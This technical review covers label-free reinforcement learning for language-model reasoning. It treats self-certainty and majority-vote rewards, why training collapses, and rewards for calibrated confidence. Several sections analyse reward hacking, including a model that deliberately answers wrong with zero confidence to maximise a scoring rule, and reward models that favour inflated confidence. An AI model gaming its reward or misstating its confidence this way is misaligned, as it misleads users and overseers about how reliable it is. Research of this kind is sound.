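In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with Intuitor on MATH. Accuracy on all three rose early and later fell. On Qwen3 1.7B, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while validation accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. Accuracy also reached zero on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The fall was smaller in another comparison in the same paper, where Intuitor peaked at 69.7% and finished at 62.7%.

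Lu and colleagues found that self-certainty became more uneven from token to token on all three models, so a higher average didn't mean that the model was surer throughout a response. An incorrect response can have several uncertain steps and still score above the group's mean, in which case GRPO reinforces it.

One experiment tested which tokens mattered by sorting each response's tokens by self-certainty and rewarding only the average self-certainty of one band. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave quick gains followed by a steep fall. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain, and validation accuracy ended at about 60%. Making already certain tokens even more certain may therefore cause much of the accuracy loss. The growing unevenness could be a result of this rather than a cause of the loss.

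Intuitor's responses also showed signs of repetition. Between its best checkpoint and its last, the average share of a response taken up by its most frequent word rose from 9.07% to 11.53%. In one example, the final model repeatedly listed and checked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, even though it had already worked out that 284 / 2 = 142. Its self-certainty was 101.60, compared with 93.74 at the best checkpoint.

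### A score can lose its value without changing

Lu and colleagues also constructed a small mathematical example in which training on self-certainty first helps and then hurts. The model can give three kinds of response to a question. The first (initial probability 0.80) is wrong and has low self-certainty. The second (0.19) is right and has medium self-certainty. The third (0.01) is wrong but has the highest self-certainty.

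The gaps in self-certainty between the three kinds are equal, and training multiplies their weights by 1, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{2\theta}$, where $\theta$ starts at zero and grows without limit. The chance of a right response is therefore

$$p_{\text{right}} = \frac{0.19\,e^{\theta}}{0.80 + 0.19\,e^{\theta} + 0.01\,e^{2\theta}}$$

The AUROC within the question is the share of wrong responses that are of the low-certainty kind, since those are the ones that right responses outrank:

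$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.01\,e^{2\theta}}$$

| $\theta$ | Wrong, low certainty | Right, medium certainty | Wrong, high certainty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 43% | 46% | 11% | 0.80 |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% | 0.004 |

At the start of training, self-certainty almost always ranks correct responses above wrong ones, but by the end it almost always ranks them below. Throughout training, it ranks one kind of wrong response below correct responses and another kind above them. Its AUROC for predicting correctness falls because training removes the low-ranked wrong responses and multiplies the high-ranked ones. Accuracy peaks exactly when the AUROC falls to chance level.

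Lu and colleagues describe the example as heavily simplified. In a real model, training also changes the confidence of each response, and nobody knows in advance how many of the rare responses are confident errors. Still, the example shows why a high AUROC before training does not guarantee that the reward will remain useful. A sample of 50 responses would usually contain at most one high-certainty error.

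### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several models on the MATH training problems with self-certainty, mean log-probability or negative token entropy as the reward. They measured accuracy every 20 updates, up to 80. These are some of their results on MATH500, in per cent:

| Model | Reward | Start | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
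| Qwen2.5 3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Token entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | Collapsed | | |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Token entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
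| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Token entropy | 63.6 | 61.9 | 52.4 | Collapsed | |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that internal rewards help base models early and later leave them worse than before training. Qwen2.5 3B followed this pattern with self-certainty on MATH500, although its GSM8K score was still slightly above where it started. But Qwen3 1.7B kept most of its gain from token entropy, and the mathematics model was still improving with self-certainty at the last measurement. Self-certainty did worse than token entropy on both Qwen3 models, the reverse of the order He and colleagues found. The two groups used different training problems and KL penalties, and their results don't show which difference was responsible.

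Two groups also got conflicting results when they trained Qwen2.5 3B on self-certainty with the same problems, batch size and KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues reported 61.2% on MATH500 after about 58 updates, but Zhang and colleagues measured 49.6% after 60. Zhang's group sampled eight responses per problem instead of seven, which seems too small a difference to explain the gap. Self-certainty training is evidently sensitive to details that neither group isolated.

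On Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, all three rewards lowered the MATH500 score from the first measurement onwards. This is only one model, though, and Prabhudesai and colleagues improved several Instruct models by rewarding low token entropy. Zhang and colleagues treat their Qwen3 models as base models, but these may have been instruction-trained. He and colleagues use the name Qwen3 1.7B for the instruction-trained version and call the other Qwen3 1.7B Base. The 4B model also solved half of the AIME 2025 problems before this training, which would be remarkable for a base model. If the Qwen3 models were instruction-trained, their gains contradict the claim that such models benefit little.

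### Formatting, then fewer second thoughts

Most of the early gain on Qwen2.5 3B came from better formatting. Zhang and colleagues sorted the model's MATH500 responses by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format. Before training, the model gave 291 right answers, but 31 were in the wrong format and received no credit. After 20 updates, it gave 289 right answers, with only one in the wrong format. The score rose by almost six points even though the model solved two fewer problems.

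After 40 updates, it gave 261 right answers. (The paper's table swaps the totals for right and wrong answers at this point, and its text repeats the mistaken figure of 235. The accuracy of 52.6% that it reports elsewhere fits 261.)

Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to a loss of transition words. They chose 14 of these, including "but", "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Such words mark places where the reasoning could change direction, so a model tends to be uncertain around them, and a reward for certainty discourages their use.

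Rewarding confidence can help at first. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B sometimes found the right answer but kept rechecking it until it reached the 3,072-token limit without giving a final answer. After 40 updates with the token-entropy reward, it solved the same problems and stopped. With more training, it could stop too soon. On one polynomial division problem, the model found the correct remainder, $-13x + 3$, after 40 updates. After 80, it added the coefficients incorrectly and gave $-5x + 3$ without checking.

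The frequency of transition words doesn't follow accuracy closely enough for this to be the whole explanation. With self-certainty as the reward, the frequency on Qwen3 4B fell from 0.053 to 0.044 in the first 20 updates and was also 0.044 after 80, but MATH500 accuracy fell from 57.1% to 52.2% over those last 60 updates. On Qwen2.5 3B, the frequency was 0.003 after both 40 and 80 updates, while accuracy fell from 52.6% to 45.4%.

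Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model needs high entropy at the start to benefit from internal rewards. They averaged the weights of a base model and its Instruct version in different proportions, then trained each mixture with self-certainty. Mixtures with up to 15% Instruct weights had higher entropy and improved. A mixture with 20% barely improved, and the Instruct model did not improve. But adding Instruct weights probably also makes a model better at following the required format, which leaves less for training to fix.

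He and colleagues object that entropy cannot be the deciding factor. In their majority-vote runs, the base models started with higher entropy than fine-tuned models from the same families, yet had lower reward accuracy and collapsed sooner. Both findings can hold, because the earlier one concerns how much a model gains, while theirs concerns how long it trains before collapsing. A base model may make easy improvements and then collapse soon afterward.

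### Calibration can worsen while accuracy improves

Falling accuracy and worsening calibration are separate problems, and the second can begin while training still helps. Take the earlier example of ten problems in which the majority answer always starts with a share of 0.60 and is right on six. If the majority answer's share counts as the model's confidence in it, the model is perfectly calibrated on these answers at the start, because it is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Each full update doubles the odds of the majority answer:

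| Full updates | Accuracy of one sampled response | Confidence in the majority answer | Majority answers that are right | ECE of majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.60 | 60% | 0 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.75 | 60% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.86 | 60% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.92 | 60% | 0.32 |
| Limit | 60% | 1 | 60% | 0.40 |

At each training step, sampled responses become more accurate but the model's calibration gets worse. Worse calibration alone need not harm training, since a uniform shift in confidence does not affect GRPO. But it makes the confidence less reliable for anyone who later uses it to decide which answers to trust.

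Calibration can also improve if accuracy rises by more than confidence does. For example, if an overconfident model goes from 54% accuracy with an average confidence of 0.95 to 59% with 0.97, the gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.38. van Niekerk and colleagues claim that RLSF improves calibration in practice, and they measured ECE on answer tokens before and after training. The results for the version that uses PPO are mixed:

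| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | MultiArith | 79.4% | 78.1% | 0.208 | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 0.429 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MultiArith | 98.1% | 98.8% | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 0.122 | 0.125 |

Calibration improved a little on Qwen and got very slightly worse on Gemma, Google's open-weight model. The DPO version reduced expected calibration error (ECE) in only one of the four cases, Qwen on GSM8K, where accuracy fell by three points. These arithmetic results do not support the claim that RLSF improves calibration on every task without harming accuracy.

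RLSF with PPO seems to damage calibration less than ordinary preference training. When van Niekerk and colleagues trained the same models with a reward model based on human preferences, ECE was higher than with RLSF in all four cases, reaching 0.512 for Qwen on GSM8K. RLSF may avoid some of the feedback loop because its preferences come from a frozen copy of the model, so confidence that rises during training doesn't change them.

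Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Accuracy* that repeated self-improvement makes models more overconfident. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat and a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In each round, the model wrote feedback on its answer and then revised the answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose over the rounds, and by the fifth round high-confidence answers were less accurate than at the start.

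The model's weights didn't change between these rounds. The study's only training was one round of fine-tuning on another group's self-correction dataset, which Huang, Li and colleagues tested as a separate variant. Their trend is therefore evidence about a model revising its own answers, not about using confidence as the training signal. RLSF changes the weights but doesn't ask the model to revise an answer repeatedly, so calibration can improve in one study and worsen in the other without the results conflicting.

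In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues report suspiciously high values of expected calibration error (ECE), up to 0.7 for Llama 2, which they describe as the better calibrated of the two models. A uniformly overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.7 only if it is right at most 30% of the time, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing on questions with four options. Some of the error may come from how they extracted the answers or measured confidence.

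Measuring ECE and AUROC at regular checkpoints during confidence training would show whether calibration or discrimination fails first. The training studies by He and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues mainly track accuracy, entropy and the reward. He and colleagues also plot the closest substitute, a correlation between certainty and correctness, for the entropy and probability rewards but not for self-certainty. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.2 increased this correlation and delayed the collapse. That fits the idea that training doesn't collapse while confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, but a higher temperature also keeps responses more varied, which could delay the collapse by itself.

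## Why does training on more problems cause collapse, and can collapse be predicted?

Sharpening each problem separately is unlikely to explain why reward accuracy can fall almost to zero. Some other effect probably links the problems. Collapse depends on how many problems the model trains on, which is one clue to that effect.

### Training sets of different sizes

He et al. drew sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k and trained Qwen3 1.7B Base on each set with a majority-vote reward. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Across three random seeds, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

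Isolating the effect of dataset size requires keeping the number of training steps equal. In another experiment, He and colleagues made one pass over each of four datasets, which ranged from about 8,000 to 56,000 problems, and the two largest showed clear reward hacking. But the larger datasets also meant more updates, so either could explain the result.

Test-time training, as in TTRL, typically uses small sets of problems. He et al. tried it with the 40 problems of AMC23, a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose and then levelled off, and the model also improved on AIME 2024, which it had not trained on. When they trained on all of DAPO-17k with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell.

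They also tested whether training on a small set is safe when the majority votes are wrong. They sampled 64 responses to each DAPO-17k problem and trained on 32 problems where a wrong answer won with more than 40% of the votes. During training, each vote used only eight responses, so one or two problems occasionally got a right majority in the early steps. After 100 steps, none did. The model had become confident in 32 wrong answers, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC23 improved.

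He and colleagues suggest that a small set causes local overfitting, meaning that the model changes its behaviour on those problems and little else. As evidence, they measured the KL divergence from the starting model, which reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. (Their formula is for whole responses. But a model that always gives an answer that began with a probability of 0.5 has diverged by at least 0.69, so these figures are probably averages per token.)

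This evidence is weak because they measured the divergence only on the training problems. Local overfitting should produce a large divergence on those problems and a small one elsewhere, so testing for it requires measuring both. The gains on other benchmarks also show that the change was not purely local.

Part of the explanation may simply be that training on fewer problems stalls sooner. GRPO makes no update from a group whose answers all agree. With 32 problems, the votes quickly became almost unanimous, so training had nearly stopped long before step 600. With 16,384 problems, almost every step brought new problems on which the model's answers still differed, so the weights kept changing.

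### Small sets can still do damage

He et al. varied the training set size with only one model. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai et al. (2026) followed individual problems during test-time training with three models and found losses that average accuracy hides. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct improved from 43.9% to 52.1% on MATH500, yet they classed 53.8% of the problems as degraded and only 0.2% as learned. For Qwen3 4B, they classed 0.8% as degraded and 0.4% as learned, since it already solved most of the problems reliably.

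Average accuracy can rise while so many problems get worse because sharpening makes the model always give right answers that were already frequent and stop giving right answers that were rare. But the comparison exaggerates the damage, because Lin and colleagues describe learning as going from no ability to full ability, so a problem whose accuracy rises from 60% to 100% doesn't count as learned.

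MATH500 is about as large as the smallest training set on which He and colleagues saw collapse. But Lin and colleagues also saw lasting damage on a much smaller set of AMC problems. Early in training, right answers won the vote on over 31% of the problems. Then wrong answers took over, and Llama's accuracy fell and did not recover. Evidently, training on a small set can still cause lasting damage when the model starts out weak.

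### A bias that every problem reinforces

Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* attributes the effect of dataset size to problems sharing the same model weights. If a model develops a slight preference for one answer, whatever the question, every problem on which that answer wins the vote strengthens the preference. In the extreme, the model gives the same answer to every problem, as the SRT paper had reported happening in practice. The votes are then unanimous and almost all wrong, so reward accuracy falls close to zero.

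Ding works this out in a model with $N$ problems that each have two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ is a bias shared by all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of its effect. If $p$ is the probability of + and each vote uses three samples, the average update to the log-odds is proportional to

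$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when + is the more likely answer and negative when − is. It is close to zero when the model is evenly split, because neither answer wins more often, and when the model is nearly certain, because there is little probability left to shift.

Each training step uses a small batch, so the chance that it includes a given problem falls as $N$ grows. The problem's own parameter $u_i$ therefore receives a $1/N$ share of the training signal, while the shared bias receives the signal from every problem in every batch. With learning rate $\eta$, and $\langle F\rangle$ for the average of $F$ over all problems, the log-odds change at the rate

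$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

If half the problems favour + and half favour − equally strongly, their signals cancel and $\langle F\rangle$ is zero. What matters is how the average responds when random variation in the samples shifts all the problems slightly towards +. The table shows this for a pair of uncertain problems and a pair of confident ones, after adding 0.2 to the log-odds of each:

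| | Uncertain pair | Confident pair |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of + before the shift | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| Probability of + after the shift | 0.65 and 0.45 | 0.92 and 0.12 |
| $F$ after the shift | +0.067 and −0.025 | +0.064 and −0.080 |
| Average | +0.021 | −0.008 |

For the uncertain pair, the average is positive, so training pushes the shared bias further towards +. For the confident pair, the average is negative, so training undoes the shift. The sign changes where $F$ stops rising, at a probability of about 0.79 for the favoured answer. A model that starts above this level on every problem therefore resists collapse, whether its answers are right or wrong.

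### The critical number of problems

Training also makes an uncertain model more confident in its most likely answer to each problem. The model avoids collapse if it becomes confident in these answers before the shared bias grows large enough to overturn them. Becoming confident takes longer with more problems, since each gets a smaller share of the training signal. But the bias's growth rate doesn't depend on the number of problems, $N$, so the bias has more time to grow.

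To calculate the threshold, suppose that all problems start with log-odds of $a$ or $-a$. Their own confidence grows at the rate $\frac{\eta}{N}F(a)$, and a small common shift $w$ grows at the rate $\eta\lambda^2F'(a)\,w$, where $F'$ is the slope of $F$. Dividing one rate by the other removes time:

$$\frac{d\ln w}{da} = \lambda^2N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}$$

Adding up this growth from the starting confidence to the dividing line, where $F$ reaches its maximum $F^\star\approx0.096$, shows that the shift grows by a factor of $e^\Lambda$, with

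$$\Lambda = \lambda^2N\ln\frac{F^\star}{F(a)}$$

If sampling noise creates an initial shift of size $\delta$, the shift overturns the weaker side once $\delta e^\Lambda$ is roughly 1. The critical number of problems is therefore

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^\star/F(a)]}$$

Halving the strength of the shared bias quadruples the number of problems the model can train on before it collapses. Raising the initial confidence also increases this number, because $F(a)$ gets closer to its maximum and the logarithm in the denominator shrinks towards zero.

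Ding tested the formula by simulating this model with real sampling, voting and small batches. The transition came at about $\Lambda=2.6$ over a wide range of settings. With $\lambda=0.1$ and favourites that start at 62%, this gives a threshold of about 510 problems, compared with 536 in the simulations. With favourites at 75%, the formula gives about 10,000 and the simulations gave 8,740. Above the threshold, the voting reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level with two answers. Batch size mattered much less, as the formula predicts. Increasing it from 8 to 128 only raised the threshold from 355 to 765.

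When every problem started above the dividing line, no answer changed in any run, even with up to ten times as much training. These simulations show that the formula is a good approximation for the simplified model, but they don't test how well that model describes a language model. The similarity between 536 and the threshold that He and colleagues found isn't evidence for the formula, because Ding chose the value of $\lambda$.

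### A test on a small Transformer

In a real network, training on one problem also changes others in useful ways. If it makes the model surer of each problem's own favourite, the problems leave the uncertain range sooner. Ding's extended formula includes this protective effect and gives

$$\Lambda = \ln\frac{F^\star}{F(a)}\cdot\frac{N k_u}{k_d' + N k_s}$$

Here $k_u$ is how much an update on one problem pushes the model towards the same answer on all the others, $k_s$ is how much it strengthens the answer that is already most likely on each of them, and $k_d'$ is the part of its effect that is specific to the problem being trained on. If $k_s$ is large enough compared with $k_u$, no number of problems causes collapse.

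Ding measured these quantities in small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, before training them on their own majority votes. The task was to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. One version of the network could develop a shared bias towards one answer. Another cancelled any such bias by subtracting its output for the input with its halves swapped from its output for the original input.

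The network with the cancelled bias never collapsed in 168 runs. After Ding added a strong shared bias back, it collapsed in 335 of 336. This is good evidence that such a bias can cause collapse. The ordinary network also collapsed more often when trained on more problems. One version collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more.

Predicting individual outcomes was harder. Ding estimated each network's risk of collapse by simulating the simplified model from the initial measurements. The estimates separated collapsing runs from stable ones well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but much of this came from recognising the networks with the cancelled bias. The estimates were also too low on average, with a mean predicted probability of 0.46 when 71% of the runs collapsed. When Ding asked only whether most runs in a given setting would collapse, the predictions were right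 71% of the time, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse.

The errors came partly from changes during training. In one network, the ratio of the protective effect to the problem-specific effect fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within a single pass over the data. However, the ordinary networks changed much less, and one that was predicted to be almost immune still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Measurements before training can therefore identify a model at risk of collapse, but they can't rule collapse out.

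Ding did not test the theory on a pretrained language model, and it only partly fits existing results. It explains why less confident base models tend to collapse sooner. But in Ding's simulations, models can train on more problems without collapsing when each vote uses more samples, whereas He and colleagues saw earlier collapse with 16 or 32 rollouts than with eight. These results may be compatible because Ding adjusted the learning rate to keep training speed similar across group sizes, and He and colleagues did not.

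A simpler explanation is that wrong votes produce more wrong votes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the accuracy of the majority answers declined steadily before performance dropped sharply, and that training stayed stable when wrong majority answers were removed using an answer key. That result doesn't rule out a shared bias, because the filtering would also remove problems where the bias had turned a right majority answer into a wrong one, so those problems would no longer reinforce the bias.

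### Bonuses that prevent collapse

Ding's theory suggests a remedy that needs no labels. A marginal-entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its answers varied across the batch. If $\bar p$ is the average probability of + over the problems in a batch, the bonus is

$$\beta\,H(\bar p) = -\beta\,\bigl[\bar p\ln\bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\bigr]$$

It is largest when the two answers are equally common overall, so it opposes a shared bias without stopping the model from becoming confident on individual problems. The theory predicts that any weight $\beta$ above one half is enough to prevent collapse. In simulations of the simplified model, a weight of one half or more prevented collapse and preserved accuracy.

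In the small Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 did with a bonus weight of 0.5 or more. The bonus kept the answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to around chance. The network had settled on a rule that gave each answer about half the time and had little to do with the sums. Ding attributes this to the many biases that problems share, since blocking the strongest one lets another take over. The bonus would also be harmful on a test where one answer really is more common.

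Other bonuses work within a single problem. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) analysed a bonus for rare answers. Collapse here means that one answer takes nearly all the probability on a problem. For groups of $G$ responses, they calculate that the bonus needs a weight above $1/\log(G-1)$ to prevent collapse, or about 0.51 for eight responses. This threshold applies if the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it is added afterwards, the weight must be two to three times as large.

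Such a bonus treats all answers alike, so it can keep a right answer from disappearing but cannot make it the most likely answer. When Hwang and Hwang tried it with Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on MATH500, it raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1. That could be worthwhile if a later step can pick out the right answer from many samples, but not if the user sees only one response.

### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues also propose using collapse to choose between base models. Developers often make this choice by running full reinforcement learning on several models, which takes a lot of compute. The proposed method instead trains each model on its own majority votes and records the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. A model that collapses later should gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key.

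They tested this on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. For each model, they compared the step at which it collapsed with its gain on AIME 2024 after one pass of training on DAPO-17k with the answer key. Models that collapsed later generally gained more. The collapse step also predicted the gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a common measure that guessing can inflate on multiple-choice questions.

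To save time, He et al. updated the weights after every problem, which speeds up collapse. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. These results look more like a fragile group and a robust group than a smooth scale, so the test is more useful for telling weak candidates from strong ones than for ranking models within either group. They also found that Qwen3 4B Base collapsed sooner than Qwen3 1.7B Base. Choosing by collapse step alone would therefore favour the smaller model, which would make sense only if that model also gains more from training with an answer key.

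The reported saving in generated tokens is a factor of 5.6, from 6.66 billion for full training of all seven models to 1.19 billion. That calculation assumes 32 problems per step, but the default settings list 64, and one comparison used mini-batches of 64, which would not fit into a batch of 32. With 64 problems per step, the saving would be a factor of 2.8.

He and colleagues say that the method requires no ground-truth labels. This is true of the training, but an answer key is needed to tell when reward accuracy has fallen below 1%, because they compute it (in their appendix) by comparing the rewards from the vote with those from an answer key. Since reward accuracy is an average, labels for a random sample of the problems would give a good estimate, so the method could still save both labels and computation.

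A label-free substitute might be the step at which the voting reward reaches 1. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, this happened by about step 180, shortly before reward accuracy neared zero. But the voting reward can also reach 1 without a collapse, as it did in the run with 32 problems. He and colleagues don't report whether this substitute would rank the models correctly.

### Warning signs that need no labels

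Without an answer key, a practitioner can watch how the model's answers change, although most of these changes can also have harmless causes:

| What to track | Warning sign | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that match the majority | A rapid rise towards 1 | The model is settling on right answers |
| Flip rate | A rise followed by a fall towards zero | The same |
| Most common final answer across all problems | One answer spreads to unrelated problems | Many problems happen to have that answer |
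| Length and repetition of responses | A sharp change in either | Better formatting or less rechecking |

Lin and colleagues propose tracking the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer has changed since the previous step. In their experiments, it fell before accuracy did. With Llama 3.2 3B on MATH500, right answers made up 41.1% of the samples while the flip rate was high, and 3.3% after it had fallen. A close vote can flip through sampling noise alone, so the flip rate mainly measures how close the votes are. A falling flip rate warns that the votes are about to become fixed, while stopping training can still preserve some of the right answers.

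With a large dataset, a problem may come up only once during training, so there is no earlier vote to compare with. One solution is to set aside a few hundred unlabelled problems and repeat the vote on them at regular intervals.

Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate to intervene automatically. It gives less weight to problems whose majority answer keeps changing. GRPO would cancel the effect of a smaller reward alone, but the full objective also scales each problem's loss. TTRL-Guard also gives a small reward to common minority answers and often skips problems that were once contested and now look settled. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy rose from 24.1% with TTRL to 29.2% with TTRL-Guard for Llama 3.2 3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3 4B.

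Tracking the most common final answer across all problems follows directly from Ding's theory and takes almost no computation. Unrelated mathematics problems should have many different answers, so the same number appearing as the answer to more and more of them is a more specific sign of collapse than rising agreement within each problem. This check won't catch every failure, since it would have missed Ding's balanced but wrong Transformers.

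Sampling several answers to each problem before training also gives a rough estimate of the risk of collapse. A large share of problems with no answer that is clearly the most common suggests a higher risk. Ding proposes starting with the problems on which the model is already confident, or training in small chunks, but has not tested either.

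## How can confidence be trained to match correctness?

The methods described so far reward whatever confidence a model already has, even if it is a poor guide to correctness. An alternative is to first train the confidence to match correctness, then use it as a reward. Most work on this concerns stated confidence, a number the model writes along with its answer. This number often needs correcting, partly because the training that turns a base model into an assistant tends to inflate it.

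### How ordinary training inflates confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two models before and after training on human preferences. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10 on a multiple-choice test of common sense. The ratings covered much of the scale before preference training, but most were near the top afterwards.

Leng and colleagues tested whether the reward models that score responses during this training favor confident responses. They took pairs of better and worse responses and added random confidence ratings to them. One reward model, ArmoRM, preferred the better response in 92% of pairs without ratings, but in only 41% when the better response had a low rating and the worse one a high rating. Given two copies of the same worse response with different ratings, ArmoRM preferred the more confident copy 87% of the time. Training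 with such a reward model teaches a language model to claim high confidence regardless of quality. The bias was weaker in a Tulu 2 model, which can act as a reward model because its developers trained it with DPO. It preferred the more confident copy 59% of the time.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, it lowered ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7. PPO-C keeps the reward model but removes the confidence rating before scoring the response. It then adjusts the score $\hat r$ using the stated confidence $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

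$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

where $\Delta$ is a running average of past scores. High confidence now pays only for better-than-average responses. But the adjustment is linear in $s$, so a model that expects to beat the average does best by claiming full confidence, and one that expects to fall short does best by claiming none. An honest 70% is never the best choice.

Evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is much weaker. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO to agree with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident language. Despite the paper's title, ECE rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

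### A reward for accuracy and honesty

A better reward would make the model's true chance of being right the best number to state. Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed one in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty, the squared difference between confidence and outcome. If the model states confidence $p$, a right answer earns $1-(1-p)^2$, which simplifies to $2p-p^2$:

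$$r = \begin{cases}2p-p^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -p^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If the answer's true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

$$q\,(2p-p^2) - (1-q)\,p^2 \;=\; 2pq-p^2 \;=\; q^2-(p-q)^2$$

The last term penalizes any difference between $p$ and $q$, so the expected reward is highest at $p=q$, where it equals $q^2$. With $q=0.8$, stating 0.8 earns 0.64 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.60 and stating 0.5 earns 0.55. Because $q^2$ rises with $q$, the model also earns more by being right more often.

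However, this reward gives less credit for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to $q^2$, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. An ordinary reward for correctness would rise by 0.1 on average in both cases.

### When deliberate errors pay

The reward must include the point for a right answer. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly reports its chance $q$ of being right has an expected reward of $-q(1-q)$, which is never above zero. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns zero, which is more than an honest attempt with an 80% chance of success earns on average.

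Keeping the point but doubling the penalty causes a milder form of the same problem. The table gives the expected reward for a model that states its true chance of being right:

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier penalty alone | RLCR with double penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.48 |
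| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the double penalty, giving up pays better whenever the chance of success is below one half.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Suppose a right answer earns $f(p)$ and a wrong one earns $g(p)$. If honesty maximises the expected reward, an honest model earns

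$$V(q) = q\,f(q) + (1-q)\,g(q)$$

Near $p=q$, a small change in the stated confidence barely affects $V$, so $V$ changes with $q$ at the rate $f(q)-g(q)$. Greater accuracy therefore never lowers the reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence. The difference between the two rewards is $2p$ for RLCR, which is never negative, and $2p-1$ for the Brier penalty alone, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. Tan and colleagues prove that it is enough to check this condition as confidence approaches zero, because in any reward that favours honesty, the difference never shrinks as confidence rises.

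The logarithmic score, another standard penalty for miscalibration, fails this test even when a correct answer also earns a point. It adds $\ln p$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-p)$ to the reward for a wrong one, so deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence earns a higher expected reward than trying when the chance of success is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues observed this in a toy task where the model had to predict the next of several options. With the logarithmic score, the model almost always named an option that didn't exist and stated zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With the Brier penalty, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02.

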